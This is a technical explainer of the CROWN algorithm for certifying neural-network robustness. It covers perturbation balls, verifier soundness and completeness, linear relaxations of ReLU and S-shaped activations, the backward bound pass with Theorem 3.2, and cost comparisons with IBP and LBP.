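# CROWN robustness certificates: bounds on a neural network's class scores and the certified perturbation radius

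## Background: adversarial perturbations and the radius a verifier looks for

CROWN is an algorithm for proving that a neural network's prediction on a given input stays the same when the input changes a little. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* for classifiers, networks that sort inputs such as images into classes. CROWN takes a trained network and one example and computes a certified radius, a distance from the example within which every input provably receives the same prediction. This radius never exceeds the distance at which the prediction first changes, and it is often much smaller.

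### Classifiers and class scores

A feed-forward classifier computes its output through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Every layer except the last then passes each result through an activation function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. In the notation of *Certified but Private* (2026), a network with $m$ layers is

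$$z^{(k)} = W^{(k)}h^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad h^{(k)} = \sigma(z^{(k)}), \qquad h^{(0)} = x, \qquad f(x) = z^{(m)},$$

where $x$ is the input (for an image, its list of pixel values), $W^{(k)}$ and $b^{(k)}$ are the weights and biases of layer $k$, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The output $f(x)$ holds one number per class, the class score $f_j(x)$, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Training sets the weights and biases. A verifier, meaning a program that tries to prove claims about the network, takes them as fixed.

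A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative, and it is linear in either state. If no neuron switches state over a region of inputs, every class score is linear on that region and easy to bound, but verification is hard because neurons can switch state within the region.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation ball

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2021) shows a photograph that a network classifies as a bagel and an altered version that looks identical to a human but that the network classifies as a grand piano. Researchers have proposed many defences against such inputs, but stronger attacks have broken many of them, which is the main reason to want a proof of robustness.

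A proof needs an exact statement of "slightly". The standard choice is the perturbation ball, all inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of the example $x_0$:

$$B_p(x_0,\varepsilon) = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon\}.$$

The subscript $p$ specifies the norm, the rule for measuring distance. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean distance. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel, so an $\ell_\infty$ ball lets every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$ at the same time.

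For images, under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) use this norm and scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, they use $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so each pixel can change by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 they use $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or eight steps on the usual 0–255 scale for each colour value, and on downscaled ImageNet photographs they use $\varepsilon = 1/255$, or one step.

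A perturbation radius, certified or not, is hard to interpret without its norm. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and shifting all of them by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$, 2.8 in $\ell_2$ and 78.4 in $\ell_1$. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presented Fast-Lin, the direct predecessor of CROWN. For one small MNIST network, Fast-Lin's average certified radius was 0.0309 in $\ell_\infty$, 0.628 in $\ell_2$ and 3.93 in $\ell_1$. The larger radii don't indicate greater robustness, because all three describe the same network and method.

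### The true robust radius, from above and below

Suppose the network assigns class $c$ to $x_0$. The true robust radius is the distance from $x_0$ to the nearest input that the network classifies differently:

$$r_0 = \min\{\|x - x_0\|_p : x \text{ receives a class other than } c\}.$$

Zhang and colleagues call this the minimum adversarial distortion and point out that it is also the largest certificate anyone could issue for $x_0$.

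If an attack finds an input at distance $d$ with a different prediction, it gives the upper bound $r_0 \le d$. A certificate proves that the prediction is constant on the ball of radius $\varepsilon$, which gives the lower bound $r_0 \ge \varepsilon$.

A failed attack, however, does not prove that the ball contains no adversarial example. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most favours a wrong class and projects it back into the ball whenever it leaves. Gowal and colleagues give an example with an image of an eight and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. They ran PGD for 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, and the network still classified the image as an eight under the worst perturbation PGD found. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the permitted size that made the network classify the image as a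 two.

Weng and colleagues report all three quantities for the small MNIST network mentioned above, which has two layers of 20 neurons. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, averaged over 100 test images, Fast-Lin certified a radius of 0.0309, an exact solver found a true distance of 0.0777, and the best attack succeeded at 0.0806. The attack distance was therefore about 4% above the true distance, while the certified radius was only about 40% of it. (For each image they picked a wrong class at random and measured the distance to that class, so the distance to the nearest wrong class could be smaller.) On a network too large for the exact solver, only the certified radius and the attack distance would be available, and a reader could not tell which was closer to the true distance.

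The lower number is usually called the certified radius. *AuthNet* (2024), a paper on building a secret access key into a classifier, computes it around inputs that carry the correct key and calls the region it measures the authentication domain. A ball with the certified radius is also called a trust region. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) use that term differently in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, for the ball in which an explanation of a model's output stays valid. In numerical optimisation, it means the neighbourhood in which a solver relies on a local approximation.

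### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

For a fixed $\varepsilon$, a verifier has to find out whether the score of the predicted class stays on top throughout the ball. That comes down to one minimisation for each rival class $j$:

$$\min_{x \in B_p(x_0,\varepsilon)} \; f_c(x) - f_j(x).$$

If every one of these minima is positive, no input in the ball changes the prediction.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every claim. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove both properties for Reluplex, the exact solver in the comparison above, which works by searching for a counterexample. Their completeness proof relies on splitting every ReLU neuron into its active and inactive cases and solving the linear problem that each combination leaves. With $n$ neurons there can be $2^n$ combinations. They tested Reluplex on aircraft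 collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, for which $2^n$ is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Reluplex avoids most of the splitting in practice, but Weng and colleagues report that it can still take a few hours to verify a single data point on a network of that size.

An incomplete verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on the minimum instead of its exact value. If the bound is positive, the true minimum is also positive, and the certificate is as good as one from a complete verifier. If the bound is negative, either an adversarial example exists or the bound is too loose to rule one out. CROWN on its own is sound but incomplete, so its failure to certify robustness is not evidence that the network is vulnerable.

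Incomplete verification is faster than complete verification. In his 2021 lecture, Zhang gave rough running times of hours for exact mixed-integer programming, minutes for linear programming on a simplified problem, and seconds for bound propagation, the family of methods that includes CROWN. Complete and incomplete verification have since largely merged. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, credits bound propagation combined with branch and bound, a systematic way of splitting a problem into cases, with allowing complete verification to scale. Its main example is $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN.

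A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) describes $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN as a function that takes a time limit among its inputs and returns true, false or unknown. Gowal and colleagues also set a limit, giving an exact solver 10 minutes per image. When it ran out of time, they tried a linear-programming relaxation, and if that failed too, they counted the image as attackable. This keeps the reported result sound, but it may overstate how many images an attacker could get the network to misclassify.

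### How hard the exact answer is

Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Their proof encodes 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part logical clauses. The network's inputs stand for the truth values, small groups of ReLU neurons check the clauses, and a final sum reaches its maximum only if every clause holds. An algorithm that could quickly decide which outputs such a network can reach could therefore quickly solve 3SAT.

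The original proofs had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* without overturning the result. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an offending input and checking it, but they did not show that such an input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU neuron, which leaves a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty therefore depends on the number of ReLU neurons. If that number has a fixed cap, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs there are. Restricting the shape of the network helps much less, because they prove that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

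One might hope to settle for an approximate radius with a guarantee on the error. Weng and colleagues close off part of that route. Let $r$ be the certified radius and measure its quality by the ratio $r_0/r$, which is 1 for a perfect certificate. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of

$$(1 - o(1)) \ln n$$

for the $\ell_1$ radius of every ReLU network with $n$ neurons, where $o(1)$ is a term that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The proof goes through set cover, another classic problem that is hard even to approximate. For $n = 10{,}000$ the logarithm is about 9.2, so, reading an asymptotic statement loosely, no fast method can promise to come within a factor of nine on every network of that size.

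This is a worst-case result about one norm, and fast methods may do much better on the networks people train in practice. On the toy MNIST network, the ratio was about 2.5 in $\ell_\infty$. But nobody can guarantee a ratio like that in advance, so the quality of a fast certificate needs to be measured case by case.

### From intervals to CROWN

The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes as the least expensive incomplete verifier. IBP passes only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron from layer to layer. If the values entering a layer have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $\rho$, the weights and biases turn them into

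$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad \rho' = |W|\rho,$$

with $|W|$ the matrix of absolute weights, and a ReLU simply acts on both ends of each interval. Gowal and colleagues put the cost at about two ordinary passes through the network.

The bounds loosen because IBP bounds each neuron separately, ignoring that neurons share inputs. Take a network with one input $x$ between 1 and 3, and two hidden neurons that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$. Let the lead of the predicted class over its rival be the second neuron minus the first. The lead is exactly 1 for every permitted $x$. IBP bounds the first neuron to $[1,3]$ and the second to $[2,4]$, so its lower bound on the lead is $2 - 3 = -1$, and it cannot certify the prediction. A lead of $-1$ would require $x$ to be 1 and 3 at once. This slack can build up at every layer.

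If the method had carried the expressions $x$ and $x+1$ forward instead of their ranges, the $x$ would have cancelled and left the correct answer. CROWN and related methods use this idea by bounding each neuron with linear functions of its inputs. Two groups had developed versions for ReLU networks shortly before CROWN. Wong and Kolter relaxed the verification problem to a linear program and took their bounds from its dual, a companion problem in which any feasible solution gives a valid bound. Weng and colleagues developed Fast-Lin, which bounds each neuron directly between two parallel lines. They note that, for particular choices in each method, the two derivations lead to the same procedure for computing the layer-by-layer bounds.

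CROWN came later in 2018, from many of the same researchers as Fast-Lin. It drops the requirement that the two lines be parallel, which makes Fast-Lin a special case, and extends the method to smooth activation functions such as tanh and sigmoid. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN certifies radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's and runs in about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons. DeepPoly, published at about the same time, derived very similar bounds using abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing computer programs.

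## Bounding one neuron between two straight lines

Weights and biases turn linear expressions into linear expressions, so only the activation functions prevent CROWN from writing a class score as a linear function of the input. CROWN deals with them through a linear relaxation, which replaces each activation function $\sigma$ with one line above it and one line below it. Let $y$ be a neuron's input, and let $l$ and $u$ be its pre-activation bounds, the lowest and highest values proved possible for $y$ over the perturbation ball. (CROWN computes these layer by layer.) The two lines have to satisfy

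$$h_L(y) \le \sigma(y) \le h_U(y) \quad \text{for every } y \text{ in } [l,u].$$

The lines may cross the curve outside $[l,u]$, because $y$ always stays within that interval. Narrower pre-activation bounds therefore allow lines closer to the curve. Any pair that meets the condition gives a sound certificate, and the choice between valid pairs affects only the size of the certified radius.

Several line segments on each side would follow the curve more closely. But Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) that the number of constraints then grows exponentially from layer to layer. Using one line per side keeps the calculation manageable.

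### The three cases for ReLU

If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is always active, and both lines equal $y$. If $u \le 0$, it is always inactive, and both lines are zero. The relaxation is exact in these two cases, so all of the looseness in a ReLU network's bounds comes from unstable neurons, those with $l < 0 < u$.

For an unstable neuron, the best upper line is easy to find. ReLU equals 0 at $y = l$ and $u$ at $y = u$, so any valid upper line has to be at least that high at the two ends. The lowest such line is the chord that joins the two points. It has slope $u/(u-l)$, which gives

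$$h_U(y) = \frac{u\,(y-l)}{u-l}.$$

ReLU is convex, meaning it never rises above a chord between two of its points, so this line is valid. Every other valid upper line lies on or above it throughout the interval.

For the lower bound, any line $h_L(y) = ay$ with $0 \le a \le 1$ is valid, because $ay$ is at most $y$ when $y$ is positive and at most zero when $y$ is negative. A slope above 1 would put the line above ReLU for positive $y$, and a negative slope would put it above ReLU for negative $y$. Raising $a$ brings the line closer to ReLU on the positive side but moves it further away on the negative side, so no slope in the range is best for every $y$.

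In *Fastened CROWN*, Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) call a valid lower line tightest if no other valid lower line lies above it throughout the interior of the interval. By that definition, every line $ay$ with slope $a$ from 0 to 1 is tightest, because a line above it throughout the interior would be positive at $y = 0$, where ReLU is zero.

### Fast-Lin's slope and CROWN's adaptive slope

Fast-Lin's parallel lines correspond to $a = u/(u-l)$. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) describes the region between them as a parallelogram with height $-lu/(u-l)$. It proves that the error at the network's output is at most a sum of these heights, each multiplied by the size of the coefficient that links the neuron to the output. For an interval of fixed width, the height is greatest when zero lies in the middle, so a neuron whose interval only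 just crosses zero adds little error.

CROWN instead picks the slope that minimises the area between ReLU and the lower line. To the left of zero, the gap between them is a triangle with base $|l|$ and height $a|l|$. To the right it is a triangle with base $u$ and height $(1-a)u$. The total area is

$$A(a) = \frac{a\,l^2}{2} + \frac{(1-a)\,u^2}{2} = \frac{u^2}{2} + a\,\frac{l^2-u^2}{2}.$$

This is linear in $a$, so its minimum over $[0,1]$ is always at an end. If $u > |l|$, the area falls as $a$ rises, and $a = 1$ is best. If $u < |l|$, the area rises with $a$, and $a = 0$ is best. When $u = |l|$, all slopes give the same area, and Zhang and colleagues settle the tie with $a = 1$. The adaptive rule is therefore

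$$a = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u \ge |l|,\\ 0 & \text{if } u < |l|. \end{cases}$$

For $l = -1$ and $u = 3$, the upper line is $0.75(y+1)$ for every choice of lower line. The area between the ReLU and the lower line is 4.5 with slope $a = 0$, 1.5 with Fast-Lin's $a = 0.75$, and 0.5 with CROWN's $a = 1$. In general, Fast-Lin's area is $u|l|/2$ and CROWN's is half the square of the smaller of $u$ and $|l|$. CROWN therefore improves most on Fast-Lin when the interval is lopsided, and the two areas are equal when it is symmetric.

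This one change accounts for CROWN's advantage on ReLU networks. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues raised the average certified $\ell_\infty$ radius by 21%, from Fast-Lin's 0.00823 to 0.00997. The 26% gain mentioned earlier came from a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, where the radius rose from 0.00134 to 0.00169. CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin on these two networks. Part of the extra time probably comes from the unequal slopes, which require CROWN to compute separate input coefficients for the upper and lower bounds on a class score. With parallel lines, the two bounds share the same coefficients.

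### Sigmoid, tanh and arctan

The S-shaped activation functions sigmoid, tanh and arctan are curved everywhere, so even a neuron whose input never changes sign needs two different lines. All three are convex for negative $y$ and concave for positive $y$. On a concave stretch, a chord lies below the curve and a tangent lies above it. On a convex stretch it is the other way round. CROWN builds its lines from these two facts:

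| Pre-activation bounds | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| $l \ge 0$ (concave) | tangent at any point of $[l,u]$ | chord between the end points |
| $u \le 0$ (convex) | chord between the end points | tangent at any point of $[l,u]$ |
| $l < 0 < u$ | line through the left end point that touches the curve at some $d \ge 0$ | line through the right end point that touches the curve at some $d \le 0$ |

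When the interval crosses zero, one can picture the upper line as a ruler pinned at the left end point and lowered until it rests on the curve. The point of contact $d$ satisfies

$$\frac{\sigma(d)-\sigma(l)}{d-l} = \sigma'(d),$$

where $\sigma'(d)$ is the slope of the curve at $d$. This equation has no convenient closed solution, so CROWN finds $d$ by binary search. A search that stops slightly short of the true $d$ does no harm, since the curve is steeper there and a steeper line through the left end point still clears it.

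For tanh on $[-1, 2]$, the upper line touches the curve at about 0.46 and the lower line touches it at about $-0.77$. With the coefficients rounded to keep the bounds valid,

$$0.582y - 0.2 \;\le\; \tanh(y) \;\le\; 0.816y + 0.055.$$

If the interval were $[-1, 0.3]$, the upper line's point of contact would lie outside it. CROWN would then use the chord between the end points as the upper line, since the chord lies above the curve.

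The same approach covers other activation functions. Softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, is convex everywhere, so a chord always bounds it from above and a tangent from below. On six-layer CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues needed 16 to 25% more time for tanh and arctan than for ReLU. The certified radii for tanh and arctan were about half as large, but the networks were trained separately, so the relaxation may not be the cause.

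### Parabolas in place of lines

Zhang and colleagues also allow a quadratic term in either bound, which can make the bound on a single neuron much tighter. With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, the area between ReLU and any lower line $ay$ is 1/2. The parabola $(y^2+y)/2$ meets ReLU at $-1$, 0 and 1 and stays below it between those points, which reduces the area to 1/6.

Parabolas become difficult to use when the verifier combines neurons. It multiplies each parabola by a weight, and a negative weight turns an upward curve into a downward one. The sum can then curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, so minimising it is a non-convex problem. A search may stop at a local minimum above the global one, and the verifier would then report a lower bound that is too high, making the certificate unsound.

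Their solution is to keep the upper bounds straight and let the lower bounds curve only upwards. When the verifier minimises a class score, it uses the lower bound for neurons with positive weights and the upper bound for neurons with negative weights. The weighted sum is then convex, so any local minimum is the global minimum. Maximising a class score works the same way with the curvature reversed.

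The CROWN paper's comparison on small networks uses the quadratic version for two-layer networks, where the parabolas combine into a quadratic function of the input. In a deeper network, the function is quadratic in the outputs of an earlier hidden layer, and the method has to use a separate range for each of those outputs, which loses some of the information that linear bounds preserve.

### Why the smallest area can give a worse bound

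The area rule is applied to each neuron separately, but a certificate depends on the whole network. Suppose a neuron's input $x$ lies between $-1$ and 3, so the adaptive rule sets $a = 1$, and the predicted class's lead over its rival is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. The true minimum of the lead is 0. The slope $a = 1$ gives a lower bound of $-1$, while $a = 0$ gives exactly 0, even though it leaves nine times as much area between the ReLU and the lower line.

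Now let the lead be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$, which a network can compute using a second neuron that is always active. The true minimum is again 0. Setting $a = 1$ gives this value exactly, while $a = 0$ gives a lower bound of $-3$. If the lead is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/2$, the best slope is 1/2, which the adaptive rule never selects. The best slope depends on how later layers use the neuron's output, so later methods choose slopes by optimisation.

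Lyu and colleagues prove that if the verifier uses the same pair of lines for a neuron in every calculation, replacing them with lines at least as close to the activation function at every point cannot loosen the network's bounds. When the verifier didn't use the same pair throughout, they found that tighter lines sometimes gave looser bounds. The guarantee doesn't help to choose between ReLU slopes, because changing the slope brings the line closer to the ReLU on one side of zero and moves it further away on the other.

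The same problem affects S-shaped functions. Zhang, Wu and colleagues give the example of a small sigmoid network with two inputs between $-1$ and 1, where each hidden neuron's input ranges over $[-2,2]$. Lines chosen to keep the area between them small, which CROWN also produces here, bound the predicted class's lead between $-0.079$ and 6.073, so the verifier cannot certify the prediction. Tangents at the two end points are much further from the curve on average, yet they bound the lead between 0.177 and 5.817. Because this lower bound is positive, the prediction can be certified.

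This may be because of how the lines fit at the ends of the interval. At $y = 2$ the sigmoid is 0.881 and the small-area upper line is 0.935, while the end-point tangent equals the sigmoid there. A close fit in the middle of a heavily weighted neuron's interval helps little if the worst case for the network lies at an end.

The same paper compares three verifiers with different rules for S-shaped functions on 20 networks. VeriNet, which minimises area, certified the largest average radius on 13 of them, and DeepCert did on the other 7. Their results never differed by more than about 3%, so the choice between their rules hardly matters on these networks. RobustVerifier certified the smallest average radius on all 20, by as much as 22%, so a poor rule can still shrink the certified radius considerably.

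### Activations with several inputs

Two straight lines are not enough to bound an operation that combines several uncertain quantities. The main examples are in transformers, the networks behind language models. Their attention layers multiply pairs of computed values to get scores, then apply softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extended CROWN to general networks, including transformers, by giving each type of operation its own bounding rule.

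For a product, planes take the place of lines. Let $q$ lie in $[q_L,q_U]$ and $k$ in $[k_L,k_U]$. Both $(q-q_L)(k_U-k)$ and $(q_U-q)(k-k_L)$ are at least zero, and multiplying them out gives two upper planes:

$$qk \le P_1 = k_U q + q_L k - q_L k_U, \qquad qk \le P_2 = k_L q + q_U k - q_U k_L.$$

Each plane is closer to the product over part of the range. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write the smaller of the two as $P_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(P_1 - P_2)$. Replacing that ReLU with its lower line $ay$, where $y = P_1 - P_2$, gives the plane $(1-a)P_1 + aP_2$, so choosing a plane means choosing the slope $a$ between 0 and 1, as described above. The standard earlier method always used $a = 0$.

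Liu and colleagues tested the area rule on sentiment classifiers, allowing one word of the input to change. The rule made little difference with a single transformer layer, but with six layers it certified perturbations up to about 1.8 times as large as the earlier method did. It did worse in a few cases, including some on the compact language model TinyBERT, which the researchers expected of a heuristic based on area.

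Softmax is harder to bound because each weight depends on every score. Given a range for each score and a fixed coefficient for each softmax weight, *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact minimum of the weighted sum without relaxing softmax. With the other scores held fixed, the sum only rises or only falls as one score changes, so the minimum has every score at an end of its range. The scores with the smallest coefficients take their highest values and the rest take their lowest, which leaves $K+1$ combinations to check for $K$ scores.

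On a small attention model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this raised the share of correctly classified images with a certificate from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. The minimum is exact only if the scores can vary independently, but in a real network they all depend on the same input. Plain CROWN preserves more of this dependence, so for full transformer blocks Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compute both lower bounds and keep the larger, which is sound because both bounds are valid.

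## Carrying the bounds back from the class scores to the input

Once every hidden neuron has a line above it and a line below it, CROWN can bound each class score above and below by linear functions of the input. A class score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. CROWN uses the lines to bound that sum in terms of the layer before, and repeats this step back through the network until the bounds depend only on the input.

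### The backward pass

Take the upper bound on the score of class $j$. The last layer has no activation function, so the score is exactly

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i g_i\,h_i^{(m-1)} + d,$$

where $g$ is row $j$ of $W^{(m)}$ and $d$ is the bias $b_j^{(m)}$. Write the two lines for neuron $i$ as

$$\underline{s}_i\,y + \underline{t}_i \;\le\; \sigma(y) \;\le\; \overline{s}_i\,y + \overline{t}_i.$$

The backward pass then repeats the following steps:

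1. For each neuron $i$ in the current hidden layer, check the sign of $g_i$. If $g_i \ge 0$, replace the neuron's output with its upper line. If $g_i < 0$, replace it with its lower line.
2. Add $g_i$ times the chosen intercept to $d$, and multiply $g_i$ by the chosen slope. The expression is now a weighted sum of the neurons' inputs $z$.
3. Substitute $z = Wh + b$, using the weights and biases that produce $z$ from the layer below. This adds $g \cdot b$ to $d$ and turns $g$ into $gW$.
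4. If the layer below is the input, stop. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The final $g$ and $d$ give a linear function of $x$ that is never below the score. For a lower bound, CROWN runs the same steps with the choice in step 1 reversed.

The sign rule is needed because a neuron with a positive weight raises the score and a neuron with a negative weight lowers it. An upper bound on the score therefore has to overestimate the neurons with positive weights and underestimate those with negative weights.

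After the first round, $g_i$ is the total effect of neuron $i$ on the bound, added up over every route from that neuron to the class score, rather than a single weight from the network. If two later neurons use neuron $i$ with opposite weights, their contributions partly cancel before CROWN chooses a line. If they cancel completely, the line for neuron $i$ does not affect the bound, so it adds no error.

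### Theorem 3.2

Zhang and colleagues state the outcome as Theorem 3.2 of the CROWN paper. To write it compactly, let $g^{(k)}$ be the row of coefficients on the outputs of layer $k$. Let $s^{(k)}$ and $t^{(k)}$ hold the slopes and intercepts that the sign rule selects there, and let $\lambda^{(k)}$ be the coefficients after multiplication by those slopes. Then, for every $x$ in the perturbation ball,

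$$f_j(x) \;\le\; f_j^U(x) = g^{(0)}x + \sum_{k=1}^{m}\lambda^{(k)}b^{(k)} + \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} g^{(k)}t^{(k)},$$

with

$$\lambda^{(m)} = e_j^\top, \qquad g^{(k-1)} = \lambda^{(k)}W^{(k)}, \qquad \lambda^{(k)} = g^{(k)} \odot s^{(k)} \;\text{ for } k < m.$$

Here $e_j$ is the vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first term of $f_j^U$ is the part that depends on the input. The second collects the network's biases and the third collects the intercepts of the lines. The theorem gives a lower function $f_j^L$ of the same form, with the opposite line at each neuron. (The original writes each line as a slope times a shifted input, which moves the constants around but gives the same function.)

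The proof follows the algorithm. Step 3 replaces $z$ with something equal to it, so it can't break an inequality. Only step 1 changes the value of the expression, and it does so one neuron at a time. When $g_i \ge 0$, multiplying the upper line's inequality by $g_i$ gives

$$g_i\,\sigma(z_i) \;\le\; g_i\,(\overline{s}_i z_i + \overline{t}_i).$$

When $g_i < 0$, multiplying the lower line's inequality by $g_i$ reverses its direction, which gives

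$$g_i\,\sigma(z_i) \;\le\; g_i\,(\underline{s}_i z_i + \underline{t}_i).$$

Both point the same way, so they remain true when added together. Each hidden layer therefore replaces one upper bound with another that is at least as large. The pass starts from the exact score $f_j(x)$ and arrives at $f_j^U(x)$ once CROWN has relaxed the first hidden layer, so $f_j^U(x)$ is never below the score.

Every layer with unstable or curved neurons can push the bound further from the true score, and no later step recovers the lost tightness.

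*Certified but Private* presents the same argument by alternating between two statements. The first bounds the target by a linear function of a layer's outputs, and the second bounds it by a linear function of that layer's inputs. Relaxing the activation function turns the first statement into the second, and substituting the weights then gives the first statement for the layer below. When the layer below is the network's input, the first statement bounds the target by a linear function of that input, which is the theorem.

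The argument assumes that each $z_i$ stays between its pre-activation bounds $l_i$ and $u_i$ for every input in the ball. Outside that interval, the inequalities in step 1 could fail. The pre-activation bounds must therefore be proved first, by running the same procedure on the hidden layers.

### From a linear function to a number

A linear function of the input is not yet a bound on the score over the whole ball. For that, CROWN needs the smallest value of the lower function and the largest value of the upper one. Write the lower function as $a \cdot x + b$. Any input in the ball is $x = x_0 + \varepsilon v$ for some $v$ with $\|v\|_p \le 1$, so

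$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon} (a\cdot x + b) \;=\; a\cdot x_0 + b + \varepsilon \min_{\|v\|_p\le 1} a\cdot v \;=\; a\cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon \max_{\|v\|_p\le 1} a\cdot v.$$

The last equality holds because $-v$ is in the unit ball whenever $v$ is. The remaining maximum is the definition of the dual norm of $a$. For the $\ell_p$ norm, the dual is the $\ell_q$ norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, which gives

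$$\min_{\|x-x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon} (a\cdot x + b) = a\cdot x_0 + b - \varepsilon\|a\|_q.$$

The largest value of the upper function has a plus sign in front of $\varepsilon$ instead.

In an $\ell_\infty$ ball, the worst input moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its coefficient, so the function falls by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients, or $\varepsilon\|a\|_1$. In an $\ell_2$ ball, the worst input moves a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction of $-a$, and the function falls by $\varepsilon\|a\|_2$. In an $\ell_1$ ball, the absolute changes can sum to at most $\varepsilon$, so the worst input changes only the pixel with the largest absolute coefficient, and the function falls by $\varepsilon\|a\|_\infty$.

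Minimising the linear function over the ball needs no numerical optimiser. It also adds no looseness, because some input in the ball attains the minimum exactly. Any gap between the resulting bound and the true minimum of the score therefore comes from the lines used to bound the activation functions.

### Why every hidden layer needs its own pass

The lines for a hidden neuron depend on its pre-activation bounds, so CROWN must compute those bounds before it can carry any other bounds back through the neuron. It does this by treating the neuron's input as if it were a class score.

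The inputs to the first hidden layer, $z^{(1)} = W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}$, are linear in $x$, so the dual-norm formula gives their exact range. CROWN uses this range to choose lines for the first layer, then runs a backward pass from each neuron in the second layer and uses the results to choose lines for that layer. It repeats this for each layer up to the class scores. *Certified but Private* calls this an outer forward pass with an inner backward pass. When CROWN reaches layer $k$, it has proved bounds for every earlier layer, so the assumption behind Theorem 3.2 always holds.

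The cost follows from counting matrix products. Suppose there are $m$ layers with $n$ neurons each, and that the input also has $n$ entries. CROWN handles all the neurons of layer $k$ together, stacking their coefficient rows into an $n \times n$ matrix. Multiplying that matrix by the weights of the layer below takes $n^3$ multiplications, and the pass from layer $k$ to the input needs $k-1$ such products. The total over all layers is

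$$n^3\sum_{k=1}^{m}(k-1) = \frac{m(m-1)}{2}\,n^3,$$

or twice that with separate upper and lower bounds. This is the $O(m^2n^3)$ that Zhang and colleagues give. An ordinary pass through the network takes only $mn^2$ multiplications, so CROWN does about $(m-1)n$ times as many. For seven layers of 1,024 neurons, the factor is roughly 6,000, against two for IBP. The difference in running time is usually much smaller, because computers handle large matrix products efficiently.

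Memory can limit CROWN more than running time does. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports that CROWN needed more than 12 GB of memory to verify one CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network. The backward passes store a matrix of coefficients between pairs of layers, and these matrices can be very large because convolutional layers often have tens of thousands of neurons.

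There are two main ways to reduce the computation. CROWN-IBP computes the pre-activation bounds with IBP and runs a backward pass only from the last layer. Linear bound propagation (LBP), introduced by Lyu and colleagues, works forwards through the network and keeps linear functions of the input that bound each layer. To bound the next layer, it steps back one layer and substitutes the functions it already has there, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of layers rather than to its square.

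On a normally trained MNIST classifier, Lyu and colleagues measured 0.006 seconds per image for IBP, 0.011 for CROWN-IBP, 0.027 for LBP and 0.25 for CROWN, all on the same graphics card. LBP's bounds were tighter than IBP's there, but they can be less accurate than CROWN's.

For example, suppose a ReLU neuron $h$ has an input $z$ between $-1$ and $1$, two neurons in the next layer both compute $h + 2$, and the output is the first minus the second, so it is always zero. When CROWN works back from the output to $h$, the coefficients $+1$ and $-1$ on $h$ cancel, so its lower and upper bounds are both zero.

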